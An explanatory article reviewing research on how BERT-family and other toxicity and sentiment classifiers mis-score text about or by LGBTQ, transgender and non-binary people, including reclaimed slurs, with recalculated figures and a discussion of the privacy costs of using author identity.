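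Human raters also disagree about whether some of these comments are toxic. Goyal and colleagues cite the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", which Perspective scored at 0.5. Of the raters who were neither LGBTQ nor African American, 80 per cent called it toxic, while none of the LGBTQ raters did. The split was the same for a comment that objected to someone's bigotry about gay people, which Perspective scored at 0.77. These are examples of unusually strong disagreement, but they show that whether a detection counts as a false positive can depend on which group of raters judges the comment.

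### Sentiment scores for 30 identity terms

The most detailed study of sentiment is Ungless, Ross and Belle's *Potential Pitfalls With Automatic Sentiment Analysis* (2023). They filled ten of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's templates, such as "This … told us all about recent wonderful events", with phrases built from 30 identity terms. A phrase could combine up to three terms, covering transgender status, sexuality and gender, as in "transgender bisexual man". They ran the resulting 29,472 sentences through six widely used sentiment tools.

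| Tool | Type | What moved the score |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Natural Language | Learned model | Rarer terms, but not most common ones |
| Amazon Comprehend | Learned model | Rarer terms, but not most common ones |
| IBM Natural Language Understanding | Learned model | Common and rare terms |
| LIWC | Word list | Mainly the length of the sentence |
| VADER | Word list | "Straight", "loving" and "spirit" |
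| AFINN | Word list | "Straight", "loving" and "spirit" |

Ungless and colleagues describe the three learned models only as proprietary deep learning systems, so their results are not evidence about BERT. The table below gives the average scores for phrases about men on the two tools that use a scale from −1 to 1. The averages are negative because many templates contain words such as "enraged".

| Phrase | Google | IBM |
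|---|---|---|
| Man | −0.225 | −0.340 |
| Straight man | −0.225 | −0.354 |
| Heterosexual man | −0.225 | −0.624 |
| Gay man | −0.225 | −0.540 |
| Homosexual man | −0.225 | −0.401 |
| Bisexual man | −0.225 | −0.524 |
| Pansexual man | −0.225 | −0.505 |
| Queer man | −0.225 | −0.448 |
| Asexual man | −0.225 | −0.374 |
| LGBT man | −0.225 | −0.350 |
| Demisexual man | −0.240 | −0.349 |
| Same gender loving man | −0.086 | −0.357 |

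Ungless and colleagues had expected queer identities to score lower overall, but all three learned models rated them less negatively than non-queer ones. IBM's average was −0.409 for queer identities and −0.444 for non-queer ones. This may be because the non-queer average includes "heterosexual man", which has the lowest IBM score of all. In everyday terms, "gay man" scores 0.186 below "straight man", but in clinical terms, "homosexual man" scores 0.223 above "heterosexual man". Which group scores lower therefore depends on the pair of terms tested.

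The word "gay" lowers IBM's score by 0.200 compared with plain "man", which is clearer evidence of bias than a comparison with "heterosexual". "Heterosexual" probably scores badly because, like other phrases for majority groups, it seldom appears outside arguments about the subject.

Phrases for queer women scored lower than those for queer men with Google (−0.250 and −0.201) and slightly worse with Amazon, but the difference was not significant with IBM. Google also scored "bisexual woman" lower on average than "bisexual man". Since "bisexual" did not change Google's score for men, that gap probably comes from the words "woman" and "man" and has little to do with sexuality. The reported significance is also somewhat overstated, because the tests treat 124 combinations of template and emotion word as independent although they come from only ten templates.

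The word-list tools VADER and AFINN don't list "gay", "lesbian" or "bisexual", but they count "straight" as a positive word, presumably because of its other meanings. A sentence about a straight man therefore scores slightly higher than the same sentence about a gay man. SentiStrength, a similar tool that the researchers did not test on their sentences, lists "gay" and "queer" as negative.

LIWC was the only tool that rated queer identities lower overall, although its dictionary marks none of the identity terms as negative. It scores a text by the share of its words that express emotion. In "This man feels happy", one word in four is positive, compared with one in six in "This transgender bisexual man feels happy". Writers usually don't mention that someone is straight and not transgender, so sentences about queer people tend to be longer. Sentence length accounted for 22.5 per cent of the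 variation in LIWC's scores.

### Why some terms had no effect

Google's score for "man" stayed at −0.225 when the researchers added "straight", "gay", "bisexual" or any of several other common terms. A neural network's output almost always changes a little when it processes an added word, as IBM's did. Rounding is unlikely to have hidden every change across all the templates for so many terms, although Google's published examples go up in steps of 0.1, which could hide a small change in one sentence. Ungless and colleagues infer that Google had told its system to disregard a list of identity terms. They infer the same about Amazon, whose system gave the same confidence that a sentence was negative, 0.613, for most of these phrases.

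Another possible explanation is that the companies trained their models on many more sentences containing the common terms. The researchers checked how often the phrases appear in Google's word-frequency data. The protected terms are mostly the more common ones, but "pansexual man" left both tools' scores unchanged despite a recorded frequency of zero, while "fluid man" had a frequency above zero and raised Google's score to −0.090. A hand-written list of terms explains this better than the amount of training data. The two companies also seem to have used different lists, because "asexual" changed Amazon's score (to 0.590) but not Google's.

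Google had promised to correct its models after Motherboard's 2017 report, so it had a reason to make such a list. Ungless writes in the blog post *TL;DR Queerphobia in Sentiment Analysis* that a news article about this sort of result prompted the study.

Such a list protects only people whose terms are on it. "Demisexual", which describes people who feel sexual attraction only after forming an emotional bond, still lowered Google's score by 0.015. This shift was small, but others were larger. A list can also make a biased tool look fair, because a tester who tried only "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" would find no bias.

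Ungless and colleagues also object that identity terms can help a tool interpret other words. "Sickening" is high praise in some Black and Latino queer communities, and a tool that disregards all mention of queerness is less likely to classify the word as praise. This is a real drawback when analysing posts from those communities, but it matters much less for product reviews.

Some Black Americans use the term "same gender loving" instead of "gay" or "bisexual", and "loving" usually expresses affection. AFINN gave "This person feels enraged" a score of −2. Adding "same gender loving" raised the score to 0, because "loving" cancelled out "enraged". The same addition raised VADER's score from negative (−0.40) to mildly positive (0.30).

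Learned models are supposed to use context to avoid this mistake, but Amazon's confidence that the sentence was positive rose from 0.04 to 0.55. Google's scores were less consistent. Its average score for "same gender loving man" was 0.139 higher than for "man", but its score for the "enraged" sentence fell from −0.2 to −0.4. IBM's score for that sentence did not change. An inflated score can also do harm. If a clinic used a sentiment tool to decide which patients to contact first, an angry or desperate message from someone who used this term might be among the last answered.

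There is less detail about BERT-family sentiment models. *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021) reports tests of two classifiers built on RoBERTa, using 20 positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative templates. Scores differed between sexual orientations in both classifiers, and the probability of differences this large arising by chance was below one in 100 million. The researchers first averaged each group's scores within each template, so long lists of terms did not inflate the sample. However, the significance test does not show which orientation scored lowest or by how much.

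### How BERT completes sentences about queer people

Nozza, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) ran fill-in tests like those for disability, but with words for queer people. In *Measuring Harmful Sentence Completion in Language Models for LGBTQIA+ Individuals*, they used five BERT-family models to complete sentences such as "The homosexual should work as a …" and counted how often the most probable word appeared in HurtLex, a dictionary of hurtful words. They also used Perspective to check whether the whole sentence was an identity attack, with a cut-off of 0.5.

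| Model | Hurtful word | Identity attack, all terms | Identity attack, worst term |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5.0% | 11.6% | 60.0% |
| BERT-large | 10.1% | 14.8% | 86.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 8.2% | 11.8% | 73.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 5.1% | 10.1% | 66.7% |
| BERTweet (pretrained on tweets) | 11.4% | 10.1% | 73.3% |

The paper gives averages of 7 per cent for hurtful words and 13 per cent for identity attacks, but the five models in its tables average 8 and 12 per cent. BERTweet's rate of hurtful words was only 3.5 per cent in an earlier test with male and female terms.

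Both measures overcount harmful sentences to some extent. HurtLex lists "homosexual" as a hurtful word, so "The LGBT person is a homosexual" counts as harmful. The second measure has a more serious problem because it relies on Perspective, which tends to give high scores to sentences that merely mention gay people. BERT-large's worst result was for "demisexual", with 13 of 15 sentences flagged (86.7 per cent). Nozza and colleagues read those 13 and found that four were positive or neutral. Without those four, the rate is 60 per cent, which is still high. The models' completions included "The demisexual was hired as a joke".

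The wording of the templates probably adds to the effect. People who write "the homosexual" as a noun are often hostile, and a model trained to predict words from context will reproduce what such writers tend to say next. It might complete "my gay neighbour" quite differently. The QueerGen project of Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink uses more natural subjects. Its 3,100 sentences combine ordinary nouns such as "neighbour" with queer terms, non-queer terms such as "straight", or no term, so each completion can be compared with a baseline.

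### WinoQueer and the preference for stereotypes

WinoQueer tests whether a language model gives a stereotype a higher probability when the sentence is about queer people. Its method comes from *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020), which compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name. In that test, three widely used masked-word models tended to give the stereotyped sentences a higher probability in every category of bias, including sexual orientation.

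Take the pair "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The software leaves the identity word visible and hides the shared words "people", "are" and "sinful" one at a time. It then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the correct words:

score(S) = Σ log P(uᵢ | all other words in S), summed over the shared words uᵢ

If the model gives "sinful" a probability of 0.002 in the first sentence and 0.001 in the second, and the other probabilities are equal, the first sentence has the higher score and the pair counts as a preference for the stereotype. The bias score is the percentage of pairs with this result, so 50 means no overall preference. The pair would count just as much if the first probability were 0.0011, so the bias score measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong.

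The first version of WinoQueer, presented in *Towards WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2022), compared sentences about straight and same-sex couples, such as "James held hands with her" and "James held hands with him". BERT-base scored the straight sentence as more likely in 73.8 per cent of pairs, and BERT-large did so in 76.3 per cent. The two sizes of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT that is trained to fill in longer gaps, did so in 46.0 and 48.4 per cent of pairs, so they did not favour the straight sentences. These results are weak evidence of prejudice, because most couples in books and on websites are straight and a model that predicts words accurately should reflect this.

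The second version deals with this problem by using real stereotypes. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ adults which stereotypes had harmed them, and built 45,540 sentence pairs from the answers. They also trained each model further, using its original pretraining task, on either 118,894 American news articles about LGBTQ issues or 4.3 million tweets found mainly through hashtags that queer people and their supporters use.

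| Model | Original | After news | After tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 74.5 | 45.7 | 41.1 |
| BERT-base, cased | 64.4 | 61.7 | 57.8 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 64.1 | 53.1 | 43.2 |
| BERT-large, cased | 70.7 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.2 | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 57.2 | 58.5 |

An "uncased" model converts all text to lower case, while a "cased" one keeps capital letters. Further training lowered every score in the table, and the tweets worked better than the news for every model except RoBERTa-large. This supports the researchers' view that text from the community is a better corrective than text about it, although a hashtag search also finds tweets by people outside the community. Two of the BERT models scored well below 50 after this training, which means they assigned the stereotypes a higher probability when the sentences were about straight people.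 Felkner and colleagues say it is unclear what such a score means, so a score of 41 is not evidence that a model is fairer than one that scores 50.

*Systematic Offensive Stereotyping (SOS) Bias in Language Models* (2023) reports a different result for BERT, RoBERTa and the related model ALBERT. For sexual orientation, most of the models had higher bias scores against the non-marginalised groups, although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the models may be biased against the attribute itself, which would fit the poor scores for "heterosexual" in other tests. WinoQueer's stereotypes came from queer people, so its finding of a stronger preference in the expected direction is not surprising.

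WinoQueer tests BERT before anyone trains it on human ratings, so these numbers are not toxicity scores. WinoQueer is also unsuitable for measuring false positives, because it does not contain harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". It contains sentences such as "LGBTQ people are sinful", which is abusive and deserves a high toxicity score whatever probability BERT assigns it.

Training on tweets by queer people might still reduce false positives, because it shows the network identity words in friendly contexts, but Felkner and colleagues did not test this. Their 2022 study did test how well the network works out which person a pronoun refers to. They had hoped that the further training would narrow the gap in accuracy between "she" and "he", but BERT-base's accuracy for "she" fell from 97 to 95 per cent of its accuracy for "he", so an improvement in masked-word prediction does not necessarily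 carry over to a finished program.

### Lesbian, gay, bisexual and asexual people

The overall WinoQueer scores hide large differences between groups.

| Model | Overall | Lesbian | Gay men | Bisexual | Pansexual | Asexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, uncased | 74.5 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 69.7 |
| BERT-base, cased | 64.4 | 91.0 | 41.7 | 43.0 | 27.3 | 33.4 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 64.1 | 58.1 | 78.1 | 57.1 | 58.5 | 39.5 |
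| BERT-large, cased | 70.7 | 91.4 | 67.7 | 69.6 | 40.0 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.2 | 81.3 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 85.9 | 81.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1 | 80.4 | 47.8 | 78.9 | 85.5 | 89.3 |

The cased version of BERT-base nearly always preferred the stereotypes about lesbians, but more often than not it preferred the straight versions of those about gay, bisexual, pansexual and asexual people. Its overall score of 64.4 is therefore misleading, because it looks like a moderate bias against everyone. The cased and uncased versions have the same basic design, yet their scores for asexual people are 33.4 and 69.7, so a finding about one group in one model may not hold even for the most similar model.

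Across all 20 models in the 2023 study, asexual people had the highest average score, at 75.9. But among the six BERT and RoBERTa models, the average was higher for lesbians (79) than for asexual people (65). Part of these differences comes from the test sentences, which vary because each group has its own stereotypes. Further training helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ people in general and much less with those about asexual people.

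Testing only an umbrella term can overstate or understate a model's bias against the groups it includes. The cased BERT-base model scored 91.6 on sentences about "LGBTQ" people, far above its scores for most of those groups. In IBM's sentiment tool, by contrast, "LGBT man" scored only 0.010 below "man", while "gay man" scored 0.200 below it and "bisexual man" 0.184 below it.

Comments about gay people dominate the merged LGBTQ group in *WILDS*, so the group's false positive rate mostly reflects how a classifier handles those comments. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of 1,000 harmless comments about gay people and 40 per cent of 50 harmless comments about bisexual people. The combined false positive rate is 11.4 per cent. Halving the rate for comments about bisexual people would lower the combined rate by less than one percentage point.

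## Transgender and non-binary identities, pronouns and reclaimed slurs

Three features of a comment can show that it is by or about a transgender or non-binary person. It may contain a label, as in "my cousin is non-binary". It may contain a pronoun, as in "Sam said they were tired" or "Sam said xe was tired". "Xe" is a neopronoun, one of several newer pronouns that some people use instead of "he" or "she". The comment may also use the language of a particular community, including slang, teasing insults or reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt.

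A text can express a transgender or non-binary identity through a label, a pronoun or a way of writing, such as the use of reclaimed slurs. A classifier could handle one of these well and another badly. A substitution test can isolate the effect of a label or a pronoun, but not of a way of writing, because there is no neutral equivalent to swap in. Most of the research on BERT-family models concerns ways of writing, with little on labels and even less on pronouns.

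### Labels

Civil Comments has no separate label for non-binary people, and neither it nor HateCheck gives a false positive rate for sentences such as "I am a non-binary person".

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of model. For *I'm fully who I am* (2023), researchers gave text-generating models openings that disclosed a person's gender, such as "… is genderfluid and", and ran the continuations through a toxicity classifier. The result was 0.06 for transgender and non-binary identities and 0.02 for men and women. These are probably the shares of texts that scored above 0.5, since the researchers compared them with a chi-square test, which is meant for counts. The gap could come from what the models wrote, from the classifier's response to words about gender, or from both.

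*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) examined gender labels in GloVe, the kind of fixed word vectors that Perspective's English model used. In vectors built from Wikipedia, the words closest to "man" included "good" and "great", while those closest to "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". A standard test of whether one set of words is closer to pleasant words than another gave a score of 0.916 in favour of words for men and women, where 0 means no difference. BERT recalculates its vectors for each sentence, so this result may not apply to it.

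Models may also respond differently to "transgender" and "non-binary". Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *SLAyiNG*, ran the WinoQueer test on OLMo-1B, a text-generating model that they had trained further on queer slang. The model gave the stereotype a higher probability in 88 per cent of the pairs about non-binary people but only 47 per cent of the pairs about transgender people.

### Pronouns

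Dev and colleagues also tested BERT itself. They wrote pairs of sentences such as "Alex went to the hospital for their appointment. … was feeling sick", and had BERT fill the blank. The possessive in the first sentence shows which pronoun belongs there. They varied the wording and used 919 names not strongly associated with either men or women.

| Pronoun | Times the word appears in English Wikipedia | Blanks BERT filled correctly |
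|---|---|---|
| He | 15 million | 86.1% |
| She | 4.8 million | 78.5% |
| They | 4.9 million | 52.1% |
| Xe | 4,500 | 0% |
| Ze | 7,400 | 0% |

The zeros were almost certain because BERT fills a blank with a single token from its vocabulary, which contains neither "xe" nor "ze". The two words appear only a few thousand times in Wikipedia, and mostly not as pronouns, since "Xe" is usually the name of a company and "ze" a Polish word.

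The result for "they" is more informative, because the word is common in BERT's training text, yet BERT predicted it only about half the time when the previous sentence had "their". Most uses of "they" in that text are plural. Dev and colleagues also trained BERT to classify hidden pronouns as singular or plural from context, then tested it on sentences where the hidden pronoun was a plural "they". It classified 83.3 per cent of these correctly when the singular training examples used "he", but only 67.7 per cent when those examples used a singular "they".

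These experiments show that BERT represents non-binary pronouns poorly, but Dev and colleagues did not measure how the pronouns affect BERT's toxicity or sentiment scores. The large substitution tests do not show this either. Hutchinson and colleagues, for example, started from sentences with "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with a phrase about disability.

The effect of replacing "he" with a neopronoun such as "xe" is hard to predict. If "xe" hardly ever appears in the rated comments used for training, the classifier has had little chance to link it with abuse, so the score might barely change. But a rare word can also shift a score unpredictably, and some of the comments that do contain neopronouns are probably hostile remarks about the people who use them. A useful test would replace "he" with "xe" in several hundred ordinary sentences, then do the same with an invented word of the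 same length. Any difference between the two shifts would come from the pronoun itself rather than its rarity.

### Tweets by people with non-binary pronouns

In *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions*, Dorn, Mokhberian and colleagues (2023) compared toxicity scores for tweets by users who displayed different pronouns in their Twitter profiles. They collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of about 4,000 users and scored nearly 3.9 million tweets with the "unbiased" version of Toxic-BERT. The classifier received only the text of each tweet, not the user's profile, so any difference in scores between the groups must come from what people wrote.

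| Pronouns in the profile | Tweets scored above 0.9 | Tweets with a swear word |
|---|---|---|
| She | 2.4% | 17.1% |
| He | 2.8% | 17.1% |
| She/they | 3.9% | 14.9% |
| They | 4.1% | 15.4% |
| He/they | 4.2% | 15.4% |
| She/he/they | 4.7% | 14.6% |
| They/xe | 5.1% | 13.9% |
| He/they/xe | 5.9% | 14.2% |

The running text of the paper contradicts these figures, putting the share of highly toxic tweets below 1 per cent for every group, but the counts support the higher figures. Dividing the number of highly toxic tweets by all the tweets collected gives 1.9 per cent for "she" and 4.5 per cent for "he/they/xe", so the second group's rate is more than twice the first's on either calculation. The median scores hardly differ, at 0.001 and 0.003. The difference is in the small share of tweets with very high scores, which are the tweets a moderation system would remove.

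Swearing does not explain the gap, because users with only "he" or "she" in their profiles swore more. Swearing is still strongly linked to the toxicity score in Dorn and colleagues' counts, although they suggest there is no link. Among "he/they/xe" users, about 60 per cent of the highly toxic tweets contained a swear word, compared with 14 per cent of all tweets. One of the highly toxic tweets was a complaint about ladybirds, which scored 0.998.

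The study has no human ratings, so it cannot show how many of these detections were false positives. The researchers suspect that the classifier misreads the way queer communities write, but other explanations are possible. The non-binary groups also received more highly toxic replies, and people under attack may respond with toxic language or quote what was said to them. Everyone in the sample had tweeted about Covid-19 and chosen to display pronouns, and people who do both may also be more likely to argue about politics.

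In a better-known comparison, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) scored tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists, among others. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), a significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than the white nationalists'. The scores came from Perspective, the service that the New York Times used for its comments, not from a BERT model. Drag queens often exchange friendly insults, a practice that linguists call "mock impoliteness" and that helps them cope with real hostility.

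A toxicity score is meant to measure rudeness, so a white nationalist who writes politely should get a low score, however harmful the opinion. Comparing the drag queens' scores with white nationalists' scores therefore makes the model look less accurate than it is. The error is in the drag queens' high scores, because an insult between friends is unlikely to make either of them leave the conversation.

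### Reclaimed slurs and the QueerReclaimLex test

In a second study, the same group obtained the human judgments that the first had lacked. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, searched about three million tweets by users with non-binary pronouns for slurs that the writer did not seem to mean as an insult. They turned 109 of these tweets into templates and put eight different slurs into each, ranging from "queer", which many people now use as a neutral term, to words that remain taboo. The writers were, for example, telling a story about being insulted, asking film-makers to stop using a slur, or wishing for another queer colleague.

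Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the resulting texts, with two annotators per text. They judged twice whether each text was harmful, first assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets (an in-group author) and then assuming that the author did not.

| | In-group author | Other author |
|---|---|---|
| Texts judged harmful | 15.5% | 82.4% |
| Texts on which both annotators agreed | 83.0% | 69.5% |

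Part of this gap comes from the annotation instructions. The definition of harm listed eleven grounds, and nine of them, including pejorative use of a slur and stereotyping a minority, counted only if the author was outside the group. An in-group author could cause harm only by making someone fear injury or by defending an oppressive system. The annotators still had to decide whether each use was pejorative, so the instructions do not explain the whole gap. The researchers also removed 88 cases in which one annotator saw harm and the other saw none, which makes the annotators appear to agree more than they did.

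The researchers then ran five systems on the texts: Toxic-BERT, Perspective and three large language models. They describe their Toxic-BERT as based on RoBERTa, which suggests it was the "unbiased" version. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the system flags. If the writers were in-group members, Toxic-BERT's precision was about 0.15 and its recall 0.66. If they were outsiders, its precision was 0.78 and its recall 0.47. Each text's score was the same in both cases, but Toxic-BERT flagged too many harmless texts when the writers were in-group members and missed too many harmful ones when they were outsiders.

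In 464 of the texts, both annotators thought the wording itself showed that the author was an in-group member, for example because it said "some of us". On these texts Toxic-BERT had a precision of 0.04 and a recall of 0.60. The paper does not give the underlying counts, but every system's recall is a multiple of one fifteenth, so evidently 15 of the texts were harmful and 449 harmless. Toxic-BERT caught 9 of the 15. It must have flagged between 200 and 225 texts in all to match its published precision and its published F1 of 0.08. That means it flagged 191 to 216 harmless texts, a false positive rate of 43 to 48 per cent.

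The precision of 0.04 makes the classifier look even worse than its false positive rate does, because only 15 of the 464 texts were harmful. Flagging every text would give a precision of 0.03, and even a much better classifier, with the same recall but a false positive rate of only 10 per cent, would have a precision of just 0.17. Comparing how often Toxic-BERT flagged harmful and harmless texts is more informative. It flagged 60 per cent of the harmful texts and nearly half of the harmless ones. Picking the same number of texts at random would have caught about 7 of the 15 harmful texts, compared with the 9 that Toxic-BERT caught.

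The researchers were looking for Toxic-BERT's mistakes, so they chose their templates from tweets it had already scored as highly toxic. This made a high error rate inevitable, and the figure is a poor guide to Toxic-BERT's usual rate. It is below 100 per cent probably because replacing the original slur with a milder one often lowered the score. Perspective was not used to choose the tweets, and the same calculation gives it about 85 false positives, or 19 per cent. That is less than half of Toxic-BERT's rate but still high for texts whose wording shows who is speaking.

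### Queer slang beyond slurs

Veloso and colleagues avoided this selection problem by starting from published glossaries instead of a classifier's scores. They collected sentences with queer slang from film subtitles, podcasts and Reddit. Their public dataset, SLAyiNG, has 3,405 sentences that annotators judged harmless, with more than 500 slang terms. One author labelled most of the sentences, and 33 volunteers, most of them queer, checked a sample of about 12 per cent.

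A HateBERT classifier marked 31.16 per cent of the harmless sentences as toxic, or about 1,060 of them. Some high-scoring sentences contained slurs, but others contained phrases such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and "drag family", which come from Black and Latino drag communities. The 31 per cent does not measure how much queer slang adds to the score. Measuring that would require a comparison with other informal English from the same films, podcasts and forums, because HateBERT may flag much of that too.

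The researchers also made a smaller test set with 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall the researchers report.

| Classifier | BERT family? | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, trained on ToxiGen | Yes | 316 (80%) | 121 (31%) |
| RoBERTa, trained on ToxiGen | Yes | 216 (55%) | 48 (12%) |
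| Toxic-BERT "original" | Yes | 217 (55%) | 53 (13%) |
| Dolma filter, trained on Jigsaw's Wikipedia data | No | 116 (29%) | 25 (6%) |

ToxiGen is a machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements, many without slurs or swear words. HateBERT and RoBERTa were both trained on it, but HateBERT flagged two and a half times as many harmless sentences. It also caught 100 more harmful ones, so part of the difference is that it gives higher scores to both kinds of sentence. A stricter cut-off would make it flag fewer of both.

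Toxic-BERT's 13 per cent is far below the 43 to 48 per cent in the QueerReclaimLex test. Veloso and colleagues compare the two studies by F1, which was 0.65 in their own study and 0.25 for in-group authors in the QueerReclaimLex test, and conclude that reclaimed slurs cause more errors than other slang. That is plausible, but F1 also depends on how common harmful texts are. If only 15.5 per cent of the SLAyiNG sentences had been harmful, the same error rates would have given an F1 of about 0.48. The two studies also seem to have used different versions of Toxic-BERT, and only one chose texts by their Toxic-BERT scores.

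### Can a score computed from the text alone be correct?

Suppose a trans woman posts a sentence containing a slur as a joke among friends, and a stranger posts the same sentence to mock them. A classifier that receives only the text must give both posts the same score. If only one should stay up, any cut-off will misclassify one of the posts, however much data the classifier was trained on.

The score could still be correct as a probability. Let q be the chance that the author of a given text is an in-group member. Then:

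P(harmful) = q · P(harmful if in-group) + (1 − q) · P(harmful if not)

QueerReclaimLex's overall rates of harm are 0.155 for in-group authors and 0.824 for out-group authors. With these rates, the probability of harm is 0.22 on a forum where nine in ten such authors are in-group members, and 0.69 where only two in ten are. Each probability is correct for its setting, so even a perfect text-only model would also need information about where the post appeared. A classifier trained on comments from news sites has, in effect, learned the share of in-group authors on those sites, so it will overestimate harm on a queer forum.

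A toxicity score of 0.9 for a reclaimed slur may accurately predict how readers who do not know the writer would react, which is arguably all the score was meant to do. But a moderator who removes the post is deciding whether it does harm where it appeared, and strangers' reactions are a poor guide to that when the post was written among friends.

Missing information explains only part of Toxic-BERT's error. In the 464 texts whose wording implied an in-group author, annotators had the clue they needed, and only about 3 per cent of the texts were harmful. Toxic-BERT still flagged nearly half of them. A large part of its error on this test therefore comes from giving too much weight to the slur and too little to the words around it. The large language models had a similar weakness. When they received only the text, the choice of slur accounted for at least 19 per cent of the variation in each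 model's scores, but no more than 5 per cent in the annotators' labels.

Annotators can still disagree about a slur when they are told whether the author belongs to the targeted group. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), 21 people from the targeted communities read 300 posts containing an anti-gay, a racial or a sexist slur. They said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first assuming an in-group author and then an outsider. For the anti-gay slur, their agreement was 0.17 with an in-group author and 0.24 with an outsider, where 0 is the level expected by chance. This is much lower than the agreement in the QueerReclaimLex study, perhaps because the QueerReclaimLex annotators had a detailed definition of harm, while these annotators had no training and gave their own preferences.

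Some disagreements had nothing to do with identity. The anti-gay slur is also British slang for a cigarette, and Perspective gave a high identity-attack score to a post about smoking twenty cigarettes at once, which hardly any annotators wanted reported. Where opinion within a community is divided, no single label is correct, and a score can at best reflect the division.

### The case for telling a classifier who is speaking

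Dorn and colleagues tested this with their three language models. They gave each model the text alone, then the text with a statement that an in-group member had written it, and then the text with that statement and four worked examples that explained the right answer. The table gives approximate counts for the 464 texts, calculated as they were for Toxic-BERT.

| Model | Information supplied | Harmful texts caught (of 15) | Harmless texts flagged (of 449) |
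|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text only | 14 | about 255 |
| GPT-3.5 | Author is in-group | 12 | about 160 |
| LLaMA 2 | Text only | 13 | about 210 |
| LLaMA 2 | Author is in-group | 13 | about 210 |
| LLaMA 2 | Author is in-group, with examples | 11 | about 70 |
| Mistral | Text only | 11 | about 120 |
| Mistral | Author is in-group | 6 | about 50 |
| Mistral | Author is in-group, with examples | 5 | about 20 |

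(The row for GPT-3.5 with examples is missing because its published figures are inconsistent.) The bare statement did not help LLaMA 2, but with examples it flagged about 140 fewer harmless texts and missed only two more harmful ones. Mistral flagged far fewer harmless texts but also missed more than half of the harmful ones it had caught before, so it may just have become more lenient. The paper's conclusion reports that F1 fell by an average of 19.8 per cent even when the models were told that the author was an in-group member, but its tables show F1 unchanged or higher for every model on these 464 texts.

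These are old language models, and none belongs to the BERT family. A developer could give a BERT-family classifier the same information by placing a sentence about the author before the text, but this would help only if the training data included such sentences. The organisers of MultiPRIDE, a 2026 research competition on detecting reclaimed language in English, Spanish and Italian tweets, set up a comparison between classifying with and without information about the author. One track gives participants only the tweet, and the other adds author information such as the profile description (*Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, 2026). *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) notes that the data contain far fewer reclaimed uses than other uses and that people reclaim slurs differently in each language. A classifier therefore has few examples for learning what a profile adds.

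Newer language models still have this problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose models and four built for moderation on the same 300 posts, with Perspective for comparison. Agreement with the community's majority label ranged from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. About 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, when given extra instructions. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, marked every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

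Agreement was low partly because the annotators and the systems were asked different questions. The annotators assumed that the author was an in-group member, but the basic prompt did not mention this. A second prompt did, and also defined reclaimed and derogatory use. It raised F1 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's system, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, and lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. ShieldGemma had the largest gain, from 0.45 to 0.64, when its instructions allowed reclaimed language. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so some of the gain came from more lenient scoring overall, which would let more abuse through. Only one of the three slurs is anti-gay, and the systems did worst on the racial one, so the overall figures are weak evidence about transgender or non-binary users in particular.

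### The privacy case against it

To take a speaker's identity into account, a platform could ask for it, read it from the speaker's profile or guess it. Each method has drawbacks for the people it is supposed to help.

Asking users whether they are transgender or gay creates a record that an employee, a hacker or a government might later misuse. *The Impact of Generative Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on AI and LGBTQ people, lists exploitation of data about sexual orientation and gender identity as one of the community's possible worries. Asking also makes fair treatment depend on disclosure, so someone who has not come out would have to choose between telling the platform and having their jokes removed.

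Using pronouns from a public profile carries risks even though the user has already published it. Dev and colleagues point out that many non-binary people use different pronouns in different settings, such as "she" at work and "they" elsewhere, and that some use several sets. Nearly a third of the 19 non-binary people they surveyed used several sets. Respondents warned that systems which connect information about a person across settings could out them or reveal a former name. A profile is also easy to fake, so if pronouns in it made a classifier more lenient, people who wanted to post abuse would soon add them.

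Guessing identity from someone's posts is the worst of the three. It can be done without consent, it can expose people who have told nobody, and it would misidentify people who do not write as the system expects. Even a correct guess may not be specific enough. A gay man is an in-group member for an anti-gay slur but not for an anti-trans one, so the platform would need to know which groups each person belongs to, not just that they are queer.

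The privacy objection applies most to storing or inferring an author's identity, and much less to using what the author chose to write in the post. A classifier that gave proper weight to "some of us" would need no personal data beyond the text it already receives, and the QueerReclaimLex results suggest that this alone could prevent many false positives. The forum and the preceding messages also provide useful context without identifying anyone as transgender, although a forum's subject may still suggest that someone is.

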